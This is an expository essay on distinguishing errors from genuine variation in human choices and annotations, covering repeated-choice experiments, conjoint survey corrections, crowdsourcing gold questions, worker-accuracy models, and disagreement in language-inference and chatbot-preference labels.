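A changed answer may not be an error, even when the change comes within a few seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that paid according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one part, questions appeared three times, separated by other questions, and the researchers didn't mention the repetition. In another, each question appeared three times in a row, and the researchers told the students so in advance.

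Of the students, 90 percent changed their answer to at least one question when the repeats were far apart, and 71 percent still did when the repeats came in a row. Forgetting could not explain the changes between back-to-back repeats, and a change of mood seems unlikely within seconds. The students were probably not reconsidering the lotteries either, because they took a median of 7 seconds over a hard question the first time but only 2 seconds on each repeat, about as long as it took to move the mouse.

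A later questionnaire asked the students why they had changed their answers. Two coders classified the explanations of those who had varied their answers to repeats in a row. The coders agreed on 52 students, of whom 79 percent said they had done it deliberately and 12 percent said they had changed their minds. Many mentioned hedging or diversifying. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try". The students could also sometimes pay about five cents to have a simulated coin choose between the lotteries, and 29 percent did so at least once.

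Hedging is a slightly odd reason, because the researchers paid for only one decision, selected at random. A student who chose each lottery some of the time was in effect letting chance decide which one to play. Under standard theory, this can never be better than choosing the better lottery every time. But it may appeal to someone who can't decide how cautious to be and doesn't want to commit fully to either answer.

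Under the true-and-error model, all of these changes would count as errors. One of the hard questions offered a choice between an even chance of $0.50 or $4.50 and a safer lottery that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. When the question was asked three times in a row, 45 percent of students gave mixed answers. Under the simple model, the chance of mixed answers over three trials is 3ε(1 − ε), where ε is the flip rate, so 45 percent implies a flip rate of about 18 percent. But many of these students apparently meant to vary their answers.

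The students hardly ever changed their answers when one lottery dominated the other. In one such question, the better lottery paid just five cents more on two of the die's four faces, and only 6 percent changed their answer even when the repeats were far apart. In the hard question, the average payouts differed by much more, about 28 cents, yet far more students changed their answers. Random utility models generally predict more errors as the options get closer in value, and the students did not follow this pattern. Having to trade one advantage against another seems to have mattered more than the difference in value. This would also explain why respondents in health studies often do better on dominance tests than the standard formula predicts.

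Deliberate variation also occurred with larger bets and in other kinds of choices. In a follow-up with ten times the stakes, where the riskier lottery paid $5 or $45, 13 of 26 students gave mixed answers to three consecutive repeats. The same was true of 34 percent of students choosing between payments now and in two weeks, and 42 percent of those deciding how to divide money between themselves and two others.

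Researchers still dispute how many of these people truly like to mix. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data would also fit a model in which people's tastes fluctuate from one moment to the next, even between questions they know are identical. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations for why people choose mixtures, and found that ordinary variability in choice accounted for most of them and a real taste for mixing for only a small share. The students explained their choices afterwards, and some may have been justifying answers they gave without much thought. But even on Adeney's account, these people waver, and a researcher would be wrong to call many of them careless.

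### Letting people correct their own choices

Researchers can also find out whether a choice was a mistake by showing it to the person who made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule the person wants to follow and the person would not stand by it after seeing the conflict. Before choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, their participants considered a series of rules for choosing. These included transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C), dominance, and consistency (someone who picks A over B should always do so).

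If a participant accepted a rule such as transitivity, and the researchers then selected that rule for payment, they used it to make the last choice for the participant. About 85 percent of participants accepted the rules on these terms. To check that participants were not simply agreeing with everything, the researchers included the opposite of each rule as a control item, such as a rule that a person who prefers A to B and B to C would prefer C to A. Participants accepted these reversed rules only about 10 percent of the time.

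Participants then made choices that were likely to break the rules, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers showed them each conflict and let them change their choices, drop the rule, do some of both or leave everything as it was. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 13 percent. In just over a third of cases, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it.

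On this evidence, 47 percent of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. A researcher who had deleted all the inconsistent answers, or corrected them to fit the rule, would have overruled the participants in most of the remaining cases. The 47 percent may be too high, because some people may revise a choice only because an experimenter pointed out that it conflicts with something they said. The researchers tried to limit this pressure by making revision voluntary and letting participants drop the rule just as easily. Still, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), the few experiments on this question all involve some form of "education" or "preaching".

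In a shorter online version of the experiment, people with lower scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to revise their choices to fit the rule. They may have made more mistakes initially or been more willing to defer. Revision works best for learning what a person thinks after reflection, which is not always what a pollster or a shop wants to predict.

### Correcting conjoint surveys

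Political scientists use conjoint experiments, which are much like discrete choice experiments. A respondent might choose between two candidates whose party, experience and policies the researcher has assigned at random. The researcher then compares how often people choose candidates with and without a given attribute. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) reran eight published studies with new respondents to examine how much errors distort these comparisons.

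Each respondent made five choices and then saw the first pair again, with the two sides switched so that a habit of clicking on the left would not look like consistency. Test–retest agreement, the share of people who gave the same answer both times, ranged from 73.0 to 80.7 percent across the eight studies and averaged 77 percent. If everyone had chosen at random, agreement would be 50 percent. None of the whole project's 9,472 participants reported noticing the repetition.

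When 75 percent of repeated choices agree, 25 percent are reversals, and the true-and-error equation gives a flip rate of about 15 percent. Clayton and colleagues use this rate to correct the original results, with the same algebra that turned 66 percent into 70. The effect of an attribute is a difference between two such percentages, so errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. If a candidate's military record appears to raise support by 10 points, the corrected effect is about 14 points.

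Inattention explains only a little of this. Clayton and colleagues had already excluded from the eight replications anyone who failed an attention check. In their earlier study of 205 people who repeated their choices after a week, agreement was 81 percent among those who passed a check and 69 percent among those who failed.

In another survey, people answered conjoint questions and conventional ones about party and policy, then answered both again a week later. Agreement was 79.5 percent for the conjoint choices and between 86.7 and 97.4 percent for the conventional questions. If blind clicking had caused all the conjoint reversals, people would have clicked blindly on about 23 percent of choices. The same rate on the conventional questions would have produced many more reversals than the survey found, so most of the conjoint reversals probably came from the difficulty of the choices.

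The correction matters most for comparisons between groups, because some people are more consistent than others. Younger, male and non-white respondents often had lower agreement. Suppose a military record really raises support by 20 points among younger voters and 16 points among older ones, but agreement is 68 percent for the younger group and 82 percent for the older. The uncorrected effects would be 12 and 12.8 points, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that older voters care more. When Clayton and colleagues corrected group differences in the eight studies, about 82 percent of the differences became larger, 12 percent became smaller and 5 percent changed direction. In one study of attitudes to migrants, Republicans appeared more opposed than Democrats to admitting house cleaners before the correction, and less opposed after it.

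Researchers with old data can sometimes estimate how consistently people answer even if the survey didn't repeat a question. People answer two questions more consistently the more attributes the questions share. Clayton and colleagues plotted this relationship and extended the line to the point where the questions would be identical. In all eight studies, the estimate was close to the agreement they had measured directly.

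The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to preferences, and the example with two flip rates shows that this assumption can matter. Clayton and colleagues checked part of it by measuring agreement separately for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples. They concluded that one flip rate per study is usually enough, because the pairs with high agreement in one sample did not reliably have high agreement in the other. This seems to conflict with the Los Angeles experiment, where the share of students who wavered ranged from zero to about half depending on the question. The likely reason is that conjoint surveys combine attributes at random, so few of their choices have a clear winner. Applying a flip rate from such a survey to questions with an obvious answer would be risky.

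A deeper difficulty is that people who make no errors can produce the same data. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people prefer A and everyone slips 10 percent of the time. The results would be the same if 70 percent of people chose A nine times out of ten, the other 30 percent chose it one time out of ten, and each choice was what the person wanted at that moment. Again, 57 percent would choose A twice, 25 percent would choose B twice and 18 percent would change. No number of repeats could separate the two accounts, because they give every sequence of answers the same probability.

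The right estimate depends on why answers change and what the researcher wants to know. If the changes are slips, 70 percent is the better figure for what people want. If tastes fluctuate and the aim is to predict how many people will choose A on a given day, the uncorrected 66 percent is right. Clayton and colleagues accept that their correction should not be used when choices follow a random utility model and contain no slips, but they consider this unlikely in conjoint surveys, where the stakes are low and the choices are difficult. They also doubt that respondents reverse themselves on purpose, since nobody notices the repeat. But someone torn between two candidates could choose at random each time without noticing the repeat. Showing respondents their two conflicting answers, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lotteries, might help, because those who had misread the table could say which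 answer to keep and those who were torn could say that both were honest.

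## Gold questions in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing companies rarely ask people to explain their answers. They divide large labelling jobs among many online workers, who may do a few pages and never return, so they need an automatic way to tell who is working carefully. Most use gold questions, which have known answers and look like the rest of the job. Appen's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes them as "the most important quality control mechanism" on the company's labelling platform.

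*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* by Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) describes a typical job. An online retailer wanted to know whether its search engine returned the products shoppers were looking for. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned 20 cents for sorting 25 search results into "matching", "not matching", "off topic" and "spam". A phone case counted as "not matching" for the search "iphone", because most people who type that want the phone. The researchers ran the job through CrowdFlower, now part of Appen.

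### From the first gold question to the final label

Le and colleagues took their gold questions from a set of search results that the retailer's own experts had already judged. Requesters, the people who commission a job, often have to write the answers themselves. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 gold questions that workers cannot distinguish from ordinary items, with about equal numbers of each answer. A worker who follows the instructions should be able to answer them correctly. Each question also needs an explanation, which workers see if they get it wrong. For more subjective questions, the requester can accept several answers, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet.

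Writing so many questions is slow. *Programmatic Gold* (Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues, 2011) proposes a cheaper method, in which a program alters items with known answers to introduce the kinds of error that workers often miss. In the retailer's job, a program could pair the search "sofa" with a guitar and record the answer as "off topic". *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues) reports that this method can supply more gold questions without raising costs. However, the altered items may be easier than natural ones, since few real searches for a sofa return a guitar.

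A new worker first takes a quiz consisting only of gold questions. On Appen's platform, people who fail are not paid and can never work on that job. In the retailer's job, 255 workers arrived, 149 took the 20-question quiz and 116 passed. Those who passed saw five gold questions for every 20 ordinary search results. Appen's default is one gold question per page. Workers see each question only once, so the supply of gold questions limits how much each person can do. With 15 gold questions and ten items per page, the quiz uses ten gold questions and leaves five, enough for five pages, or 45 ordinary answers.

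The requester also sets a minimum accuracy. If a worker's score on gold questions falls below it, the platform removes the worker, discards all their answers and collects new ones from other people. A short quiz is a rough filter. Suppose a quiz has ten yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of 70 percent. Someone who would get 80 percent right in the long run fails 12 percent of the time. Someone who would get 60 percent right passes 38 percent of the time, and someone who clicks at random passes 17 percent of the time.

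A high failure rate can also mean that the gold answers are wrong or ambiguous. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, workers can contest a question and the requester can then correct or disable it, which updates everyone's scores and can let removed workers back in. Workers can also come to recognise the questions in a small gold set, so Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes a way to regularly drop older questions. It also drops any that are too subjective.

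Finally, the platform combines the remaining answers. In an example from Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score*, eight workers classify a burrito as beef, chicken or vegetarian. The platform weights each vote by the worker's trust score, which reflects their accuracy on gold questions. The trust scores of the workers who chose beef add up to 4.47 out of a total of 7.25, so beef wins with a "confidence" of 62 percent.

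This is a share of the weighted vote, not the probability that the burrito contains beef. The weights made almost no difference. No trust score can exceed 1, so the totals imply that five of the eight workers chose beef, or 62.5 percent without weighting. Workers who remain after a platform removes low scorers tend to have similar weights.

Appen advises against using its platform for surveys, because subjective answers bypass quality controls such as gold questions.

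### Confusion matrices

An accuracy score does not show what kind of errors a worker makes. In the retailer's job, about 83 percent of the test results were "not matching". If the gold questions had the same mix of answers, a worker who always answered "not matching" would pass an 80 percent threshold without reading anything.

A confusion matrix gives more detail. It has a row for each true category and a column for each label, and each entry is the probability that the worker gives that label to an item from that category. If a worker always clicks "not matching", all the rows are the same, so the labels provide no information about the items. A worker who reverses two categories every time has an accuracy of zero, but is as useful as a perfect worker once the researcher knows about the reversal.

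Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which could be "matching" and "not matching". Suppose that 20 percent of search results match and that three workers have judged the same one:

| Worker | Chance of answering "matching" if the result matches | Chance of answering "matching" if it doesn't | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Matching |
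| B | 65% | 30% | Matching |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not matching |

To find out how probable each category is, we multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each worker would give the answer they gave:

matching: 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

not matching: 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

The probability that the result matches is 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 percent, although two of the three workers said it did. The probability is low partly because matching results are rare. If the two categories were equally common, it would be 34 percent, so worker C's answer would still outweigh those of the other two, who often give false matches.

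### Estimating accuracy without gold

With enough gold questions, a researcher can fill in a confusion matrix by counting. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the matrix when nobody knows the right answers, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were studying medical records, in which several doctors might record the same patient's history differently.

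Their method alternates between estimating each item's true category and estimating each worker's accuracy. It usually starts by treating the share of votes for each category as the probability that the item belongs to it. It then uses those probabilities to estimate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each category is. It uses these estimates to recalculate each item's category probabilities, as in the example with three workers. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

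An item can count partly towards both categories. In the example, the search result has an 11 percent chance of matching. When the method next estimates worker A's confusion matrix, it counts A's answer as 0.11 of a correct "matching" label and 0.89 of a false one. If A often says "matching" when more reliable workers disagree, the false fractions add up, and the method then gives less weight to A's "matching" votes.

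Without gold, this method depends on most workers being right more often than not. If we swapped the names of the two categories and reversed every worker's confusion matrix, the model would fit the same answers equally well. The method normally settles on the version closest to the majority vote, and Passonneau and Carpenter note that it fails if too many workers deliberately give wrong answers. A few gold items help identify the right version, because the researcher can fix the categories of those items in every round.

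Gold questions also help when most workers make the same error. If they all think a phone case matches the search "iphone", their agreement will make them look accurate. Gold questions about phone cases would reveal the problem, but questions about sofas would not, so a few gold items correct only the kinds of error they cover.

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that a worker is equally accurate on every item in a category. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) found that the model did not reproduce important patterns in real ratings, and extended it to allow some items to be harder than others. If a model ignores difficulty, hard items can make workers look more reliable than they are. In one project that Passonneau and Carpenter mention, annotators looking for names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones, which increased their agreement.

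The results in practice are mixed. Le and colleagues cite work by Panagiotis Ipeirotis in which weighting workers by their error rates on gold questions raised accuracy in classifying films from 95 to 99.8 percent. But *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that methods based on confusion matrices were less accurate on average across data sets than a simple majority vote. Platforms often select good workers in advance and collect several labels for each item, which leaves less for a model to correct. A confusion matrix also needs a lot of data. With four categories, it contains 12 separate probabilities for each worker, and someone who labels only 45 items provides little evidence about most of them.

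The method assumes that every item has one true category, which is the main difficulty in using it for preferences. Applied to comparisons like the necklace pair, it would tend to treat the more popular reply as the right answer. People who like detail would then appear inaccurate, and the method would give their votes less weight on other pairs too.

### How many control questions to use

Every control question uses time that a worker could spend on a target item. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, calculated the best balance for jobs in which workers estimate a quantity, such as the price of a household item. In their simplest model,

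answer = true value + worker's bias + random error.

A worker's bias is how much too high or too low their answers are on average. The random error has the same variance, σ², for every worker. Each worker answers ℓ questions, made up of k control items and ℓ − k targets. The researcher can use the control items in two ways.

The two-stage estimator first finds each worker's average error on the control items. It then subtracts this from the worker's other answers and averages the corrected answers for each target. If r workers answer each target, the expected squared error is

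(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k).

The first part is the error that would remain if the researcher knew every worker's bias exactly. The extra 1/k comes from estimating each bias from only k answers. More control items reduce this extra error, but they also reduce r because they leave workers less time for the targets. The best value of k is roughly √ℓ.

A worker who answers 100 questions should therefore get about ten control items, and the exact formula gives nine. Using one or 50 instead of nine would increase the expected squared error by about 65 percent. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the researcher must estimate more about each person, and the rule becomes roughly √(3ℓ), or 17 control items for 100 questions.

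The joint estimator finds the true values and biases that together make all the answers most probable. As in Dawid and Skene's method, a worker's agreement with others on the target items provides evidence about their accuracy. The best number of control items is then about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and n is the number of target items. With 100 answers per worker, that is five control items for 400 targets and one for 10,000.

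The joint estimator still needs that one, because it cannot detect a shared bias from the answers alone. If every worker guesses $5 too low, their answers look exactly like those of unbiased workers pricing items that cost $5 less. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked 155 students to guess the prices of 80 household items, all the students tended to guess too low. By contrast, 386 people who predicted the margins of American football games had no consistent bias but differed in how erratic their predictions were.

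These rules depend on the model being right. To test this, the researchers simulated workers with biases but analysed their answers with a model that assumed there were none. The two-stage estimator's best number of control items was still close to the prediction. The joint estimator needed almost half of all questions to be control items, and was still much less accurate than the two-stage estimator. Because it used the biased target answers to evaluate the workers, the faulty assumption affected its estimates of both the workers and the targets. With the real price data, the best number of control items was also somewhat higher than predicted, but following the rule reduced accuracy only slightly.

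The square-root rule is therefore the safer choice when a researcher doubts the model. It may still be optimistic for ordinary jobs, because Liu, Steyvers and Ihler chose their control items at random from the same set as the targets, which made the transfer assumption true by design. Requesters who pick unusually clear gold questions cannot rely on that assumption, however many they use. In a job about preferences, even a perfectly estimated "bias" could be a worker's taste. If someone consistently gives longer replies higher ratings than the control answers do, the correction would subtract that preference from their other ratings.

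### What workers learn from gold questions

Gold questions can also change later answers, especially when workers receive feedback. Le and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers to five versions of the retailer's job, in which "not matching" was the right answer to between 8 and 84 percent of the gold questions. Workers in every version judged the same test results, about 83 percent of which were "not matching".

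Workers used the "not matching" label more when it had been common in the gold questions. They correctly identified 70 percent of the "not matching" test results when the label's share of the gold questions was lowest, and 83 percent when it was highest. Their overall accuracy rose from 69 to 79 percent. Leaning towards the most common answer also raises accuracy, so this increase does not show that workers had become better at judging products. Airport screeners respond similarly to a higher share of targets.

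When the researchers combined the answers by majority vote, the version with a balanced mix of gold answers (45 percent "matching" and 47 percent "not matching") was the most accurate. The majority was right on 87.7 percent of the test results, compared with 85 percent when the gold had almost the same mix as the test results. The published percentages suggest that there were about 600 test results, so the difference is only 16 of them. Between 17 and 37 workers passed the quiz in each version, and some may have remembered earlier runs of the job, in which about 80 percent of results matched. The evidence that the mix shifts people's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that a balanced mix is best.

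Hettiachchi and colleagues studied feedback on a task with a clearer right answer. They asked workers to draw boxes around all the faces in photographs containing up to 14 faces. Workers became less accurate as the number of faces increased. Of the five remedies the researchers tried, only visible gold, which means telling workers at intervals how well they have done on gold questions, improved the boxes. The other four were paying more for photographs with more faces, offering bonuses, splitting up the task, and having workers improve each other's boxes.

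The best version tested workers at the start and regularly afterwards, with warnings and bonuses based on their results. It improved accuracy by 7.5 percent over having no visible gold questions and by 5.7 percent over a basic version. Because the best version combined feedback with rewards and penalties, the gain can't all be attributed to learning, although the basic version also helped.

Feedback helps here because the faces are in the photograph regardless of the worker's opinion. A worker who learns they missed a small face in the background can look more carefully next time. Feedback can also explain a convention the worker could not have guessed, such as how to label phone cases.

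When workers are asked which reply they prefer, they learn from the same feedback what the requester prefers. Suppose 70 percent of workers like short replies and 30 percent like long ones, but every gold answer favours the short reply. Workers who like detail can keep giving their own opinion and lose the job, or they can start choosing short replies. Either way, everyone will appear to prefer short replies in the final data. The requester will also see higher scores on gold questions and more agreement between workers, both of which would be signs of success in the face-drawing task.

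None of these experiments measured this effect on preferences, but it is plausible because workers in the retailer's job adjusted their answers to match the gold. Appen lets requesters hide the correct answers so that workers do not learn which questions were gold. This keeps the gold from teaching workers what to answer, but a worker with unusual tastes can still fall below the accuracy threshold and be excluded.

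### Paying workers according to gold answers

A requester can also use gold questions to set workers' pay. *Double or Nothing* (Nihar Shah and Dengyong Zhou, 2015) presents a payment rule that encourages workers to skip any question when their confidence is below a level T, which the requester chooses. The bonus starts at a small amount. For each gold question, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero.

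If T is 80 percent, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.25. A worker who is 90 percent sure of an answer and gives it can expect to multiply the bonus by 0.90 × 1.25, or 1.125. A worker who is 60 percent sure can expect to multiply it by only 0.75, so skipping is better. With a starting bonus of 10 cents and five gold questions, a worker earns about 31 cents for five correct answers, 24 cents for four correct answers and a skip, and nothing for four correct answers and an error. Workers don't know which questions are gold, so they have the same reason to be honest about their confidence on every question.

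Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule gives workers this incentive while also paying no bonus to those who answer at least one gold question and get all their gold answers wrong. In experiments with several hundred workers, they found fewer errors at the same or lower cost. However, the rule penalizes lapses heavily. A worker who knows every answer but misclicks 5 percent of the time would lose the whole bonus in 23 percent of jobs with five gold questions.

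On a factual question, a worker's confidence that an answer is true is usually close to their confidence that the requester has marked it correct. On a preference question, the two can differ greatly. A worker may be certain that they like the longer reply and equally certain that the requester expects the shorter one. The payment rule then gives them a reason to choose the shorter reply, or to skip the question if they can't guess what the requester wants. Both choices keep an unusual preference out of the data.

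### Two exclusions from a hate-speech study

Requesters often combine control items with other measures, such as agreement between workers. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, did this when they hired annotators to label German comments on political parties' TikTok videos. The annotators answered yes or no to whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. Some items were attention checks that told the annotator which answers to select.

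Eight people took a qualification test with 50 comments, and the researchers excluded two of them. One of the two had passed two of three attention checks (67 percent), below the 80 percent minimum. With only three checks, that minimum allowed no errors. Someone who passes 90 percent of such checks in the long run would still fail at least one of three 27 percent of the time. By the Wilson formula, two passes out of three are compatible with a long-run pass rate of 21 to 94 percent.

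The other excluded annotator passed the attention checks but agreed little with colleagues about whether a comment was negative, with an average Cohen's kappa (κ) of 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This person had evidently read the instructions in the checks, but may have misunderstood the second question, answered it carelessly, or had a different view of what counts as hostility. The checks could not distinguish these explanations, because following an instruction to select "yes" requires no judgement about immigrants.

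The six remaining annotators passed every check in the main part of the study but often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. One annotator labelled 37 percent of comments in the main part as anti-immigrant, while another labelled 16 percent. Across the whole study, the first annotator labelled 65 percent of comments on welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, compared with 18 to 33 percent for the others, but labelled comments that simply cheered for a party much as the others did. This looks more like a different view of certain arguments than general carelessness.

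Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not select annotators by political orientation, which may affect how people interpret such comments. They later asked an expert to label 120 of the comments, and the expert added notes to 45 of them. In one note, the expert described a comment as taking a "restrictive position, but no clear derogation". Similar notes from the annotator with the 0.13 score might have shown whether that person misunderstood the question or distinguished policy from hostility differently.

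## Labelling tasks with more than one valid answer

A gold question needs an answer that every careful annotator would give. Some tasks that seem factual still allow more than one valid answer. In natural language inference, the annotator assumes that a premise is true and labels a hypothesis "entailment" if it must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

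*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) gives an example that 100 people labelled. The premise is that technological advances generally come in waves, and the hypothesis is that advances in electronics come in waves. Of the 100 people, 82 chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. Neutral is defensible because "generally" allows electronics to be an exception. The single vote for contradiction looks like a mistake, but the vote count alone isn't enough to confirm that.

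### Asking annotators to review their own labels

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate errors from legitimate variation by going back to the annotators. They gave 500 items from a collection known for disagreement to four people (master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers). In the first round, each annotator chose one or more labels per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explained labels.

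At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names, and said whether each one made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation, regardless of what the other annotators said.

Merging identical labels on the same item leaves 878 labels, of which 129 (14.7 percent) were errors by this definition. Without the errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each, so much of the variation remained.

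Some of the errors are obvious. In one item, the premise is that certain people made little effort to convert the inhabitants of Asia to Christianity, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. An annotator chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation may have been meant for another item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it.

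Another item is harder to judge. Its premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and its hypothesis is that preprints "can cost as much as $5".

| Label | Explanation | Verdict of whoever wrote it | Verdict of the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4: $5 for a piece of newspaper | Rejects | All reject | Error |
| Neutral | Annotators 1 and 3: the premise gives no maximum price | Both accept | All accept | Valid |
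| Contradiction | Annotator 2: the premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejects | 1 rejects, 3 and 4 accept | Error |

The Contradiction label counts as an error only because annotator 2 wrote the explanation. If annotator 3 or 4 had written it and judged it as they did here, the label would be valid. Annotator 2 may have misread the premise at first, or may have been persuaded on review by the argument about the missing maximum. The definition counts the label as an error in either case.

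### Detecting the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether other methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. A random ranking would put about 15 errors in the top 100. The best traditional detector, which trains a small language model on the labels and flags those the model gives a low probability during training, found about 24. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, scored how well each explanation supported its label and found 46. Ranking labels by how often the other annotators had accepted the explanations for them put 47 errors in the top 100.

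Ranking labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them found 42, partly because of how errors are defined. A label counts as an error only if everyone who chose it rejects it, so labels with fewer supporters become errors more easily. Annotators failed to accept about 11 percent of their own explanations. If they did this at random, about 11 percent of labels with one supporter would become errors, but only about 1 percent of labels with two. The definition therefore tends to mark unusual answers as errors even if the people who gave them were no less careful.

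The newspaper item also shows why a perfect score may be impossible. In a sample exchange from the paper, a GPT model gave annotator 2's explanation a 90 percent probability of making sense. The model was wrong by the self-review standard, although two of the four annotators agreed with it. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but better reasoning may not help them much to predict which annotators will change their minds.

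Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tested in *EVADE* whether removing the errors improves training data. They trained two small language models on the labels, then measured how closely the models predicted the split in 100 crowdworkers' votes on other items. Removing the errors made the predictions worse. For both models, the gap between predicted and actual votes grew from 0.17 to 0.25, where zero is a perfect match. Some of the rejected labels may be ones that many other people would choose. A simpler explanation is that the training data gave every remaining label equal weight, so an item that went from two labels to one appeared unanimous.

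### What self-review misses

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the reviews and found that whether annotators rejected their own explanations depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. Under its model, a typical annotator rejects about 7 percent of their own explanations. An annotator one standard deviation above that would reject about 21 percent, and one a standard deviation below would reject about 2 percent. These figures are rough because there were only four annotators.

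An annotator who rejects many of their own explanations may have been careless in the first round or strict in the second. Strictness seems more likely, because when Chew and colleagues analysed everyone's verdicts together, acceptance varied a great deal with the judge but very little with the writer. If one annotator had been much more careless than the rest, the others should have rejected more of that person's explanations too. An error rate from self-review therefore partly measures how strict people are as reviewers.

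Chew and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items, and suggest that people saw their choices on these items as coherent even when others disagreed. But they count an item as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one of its labels. Accepting an explanation therefore makes its item more likely to be counted as ambiguous, so the finding is partly circular.

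Self-review can't detect a stable misunderstanding. Chew and colleagues describe "neutral" as meaning that the premise and hypothesis are unrelated, while Weber-Genzel and colleagues use it when the hypothesis is neither true nor false. An annotator who took the first, narrower definition literally would not call the newspaper item neutral, since both sentences are about the price of preprints, and would see nothing wrong with that decision a month later.

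Social pressure could distort the reviews. Annotators who recognise their own explanation may defend it to appear consistent, although the delay and the lack of names make this less likely. Others may abandon a defensible reading when they see that nobody shares it, just as participants in economics experiments may revise a choice because a researcher has pointed out a conflict.

A sensible explanation may also have little to do with the original choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between chatbot replies and explain their choices. For four of each person's choices, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked. Participants detected only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One person chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other reply, which says that Lucifer is a planet, praised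 it as "specific and accurate".

Some participants may have noticed a swap and said nothing, and some explanations described the reply the participant had really chosen. The page also didn't show the two replies side by side. The VariErr annotators had more training and explained each label as they gave it, so they might do better, but nobody tested this by swapping their labels.

Reviewing explanations is likely to be even less useful for preferences than for language inference, where an explanation can fail because it misdescribes the premise. "I like more detail" always makes sense as a reason for choosing a longer reply, so an annotator who had clicked at random could still accept it on review.

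### Coding the causes of disagreement

When researchers can't return to the annotators, they have to infer the causes of disagreement from the items. Xu and colleagues write that over 30 percent of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25 percent of those cases should count as pure annotation error. They cite a study of diverging preferences by Zhang and colleagues, who did not measure annotation error. The 25 percent figure appears to be what remained after Zhang and colleagues linked more than three quarters of disagreements to taste or vague prompts.

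Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of replies as diverging when annotators preferred different replies, unless all the judgements were ties or slight preferences. They read 100 diverging pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the exact set of causes was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

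The most common cause was verbosity, which applied to 38 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. In each dataset the percentages for all ten causes add up to about 160, so many pairs had more than one cause.

One of the causes, "errors", applies to 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. It covers errors in the chatbot's replies, such as invented facts, which some annotators may miss or consider less serious than others do. The list has no category for annotators who misclicked or stopped reading, so we can't tell from the study what share of the disagreements came from annotator mistakes.

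### Expert answers as a key

Requesters often treat expert answers as correct when they write gold questions. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Some of these disagreements presumably involve one expert calling a tie, but on about half the pairs, an answer key based on the experts would still depend on which expert the requester asked or on a rule for breaking ties.

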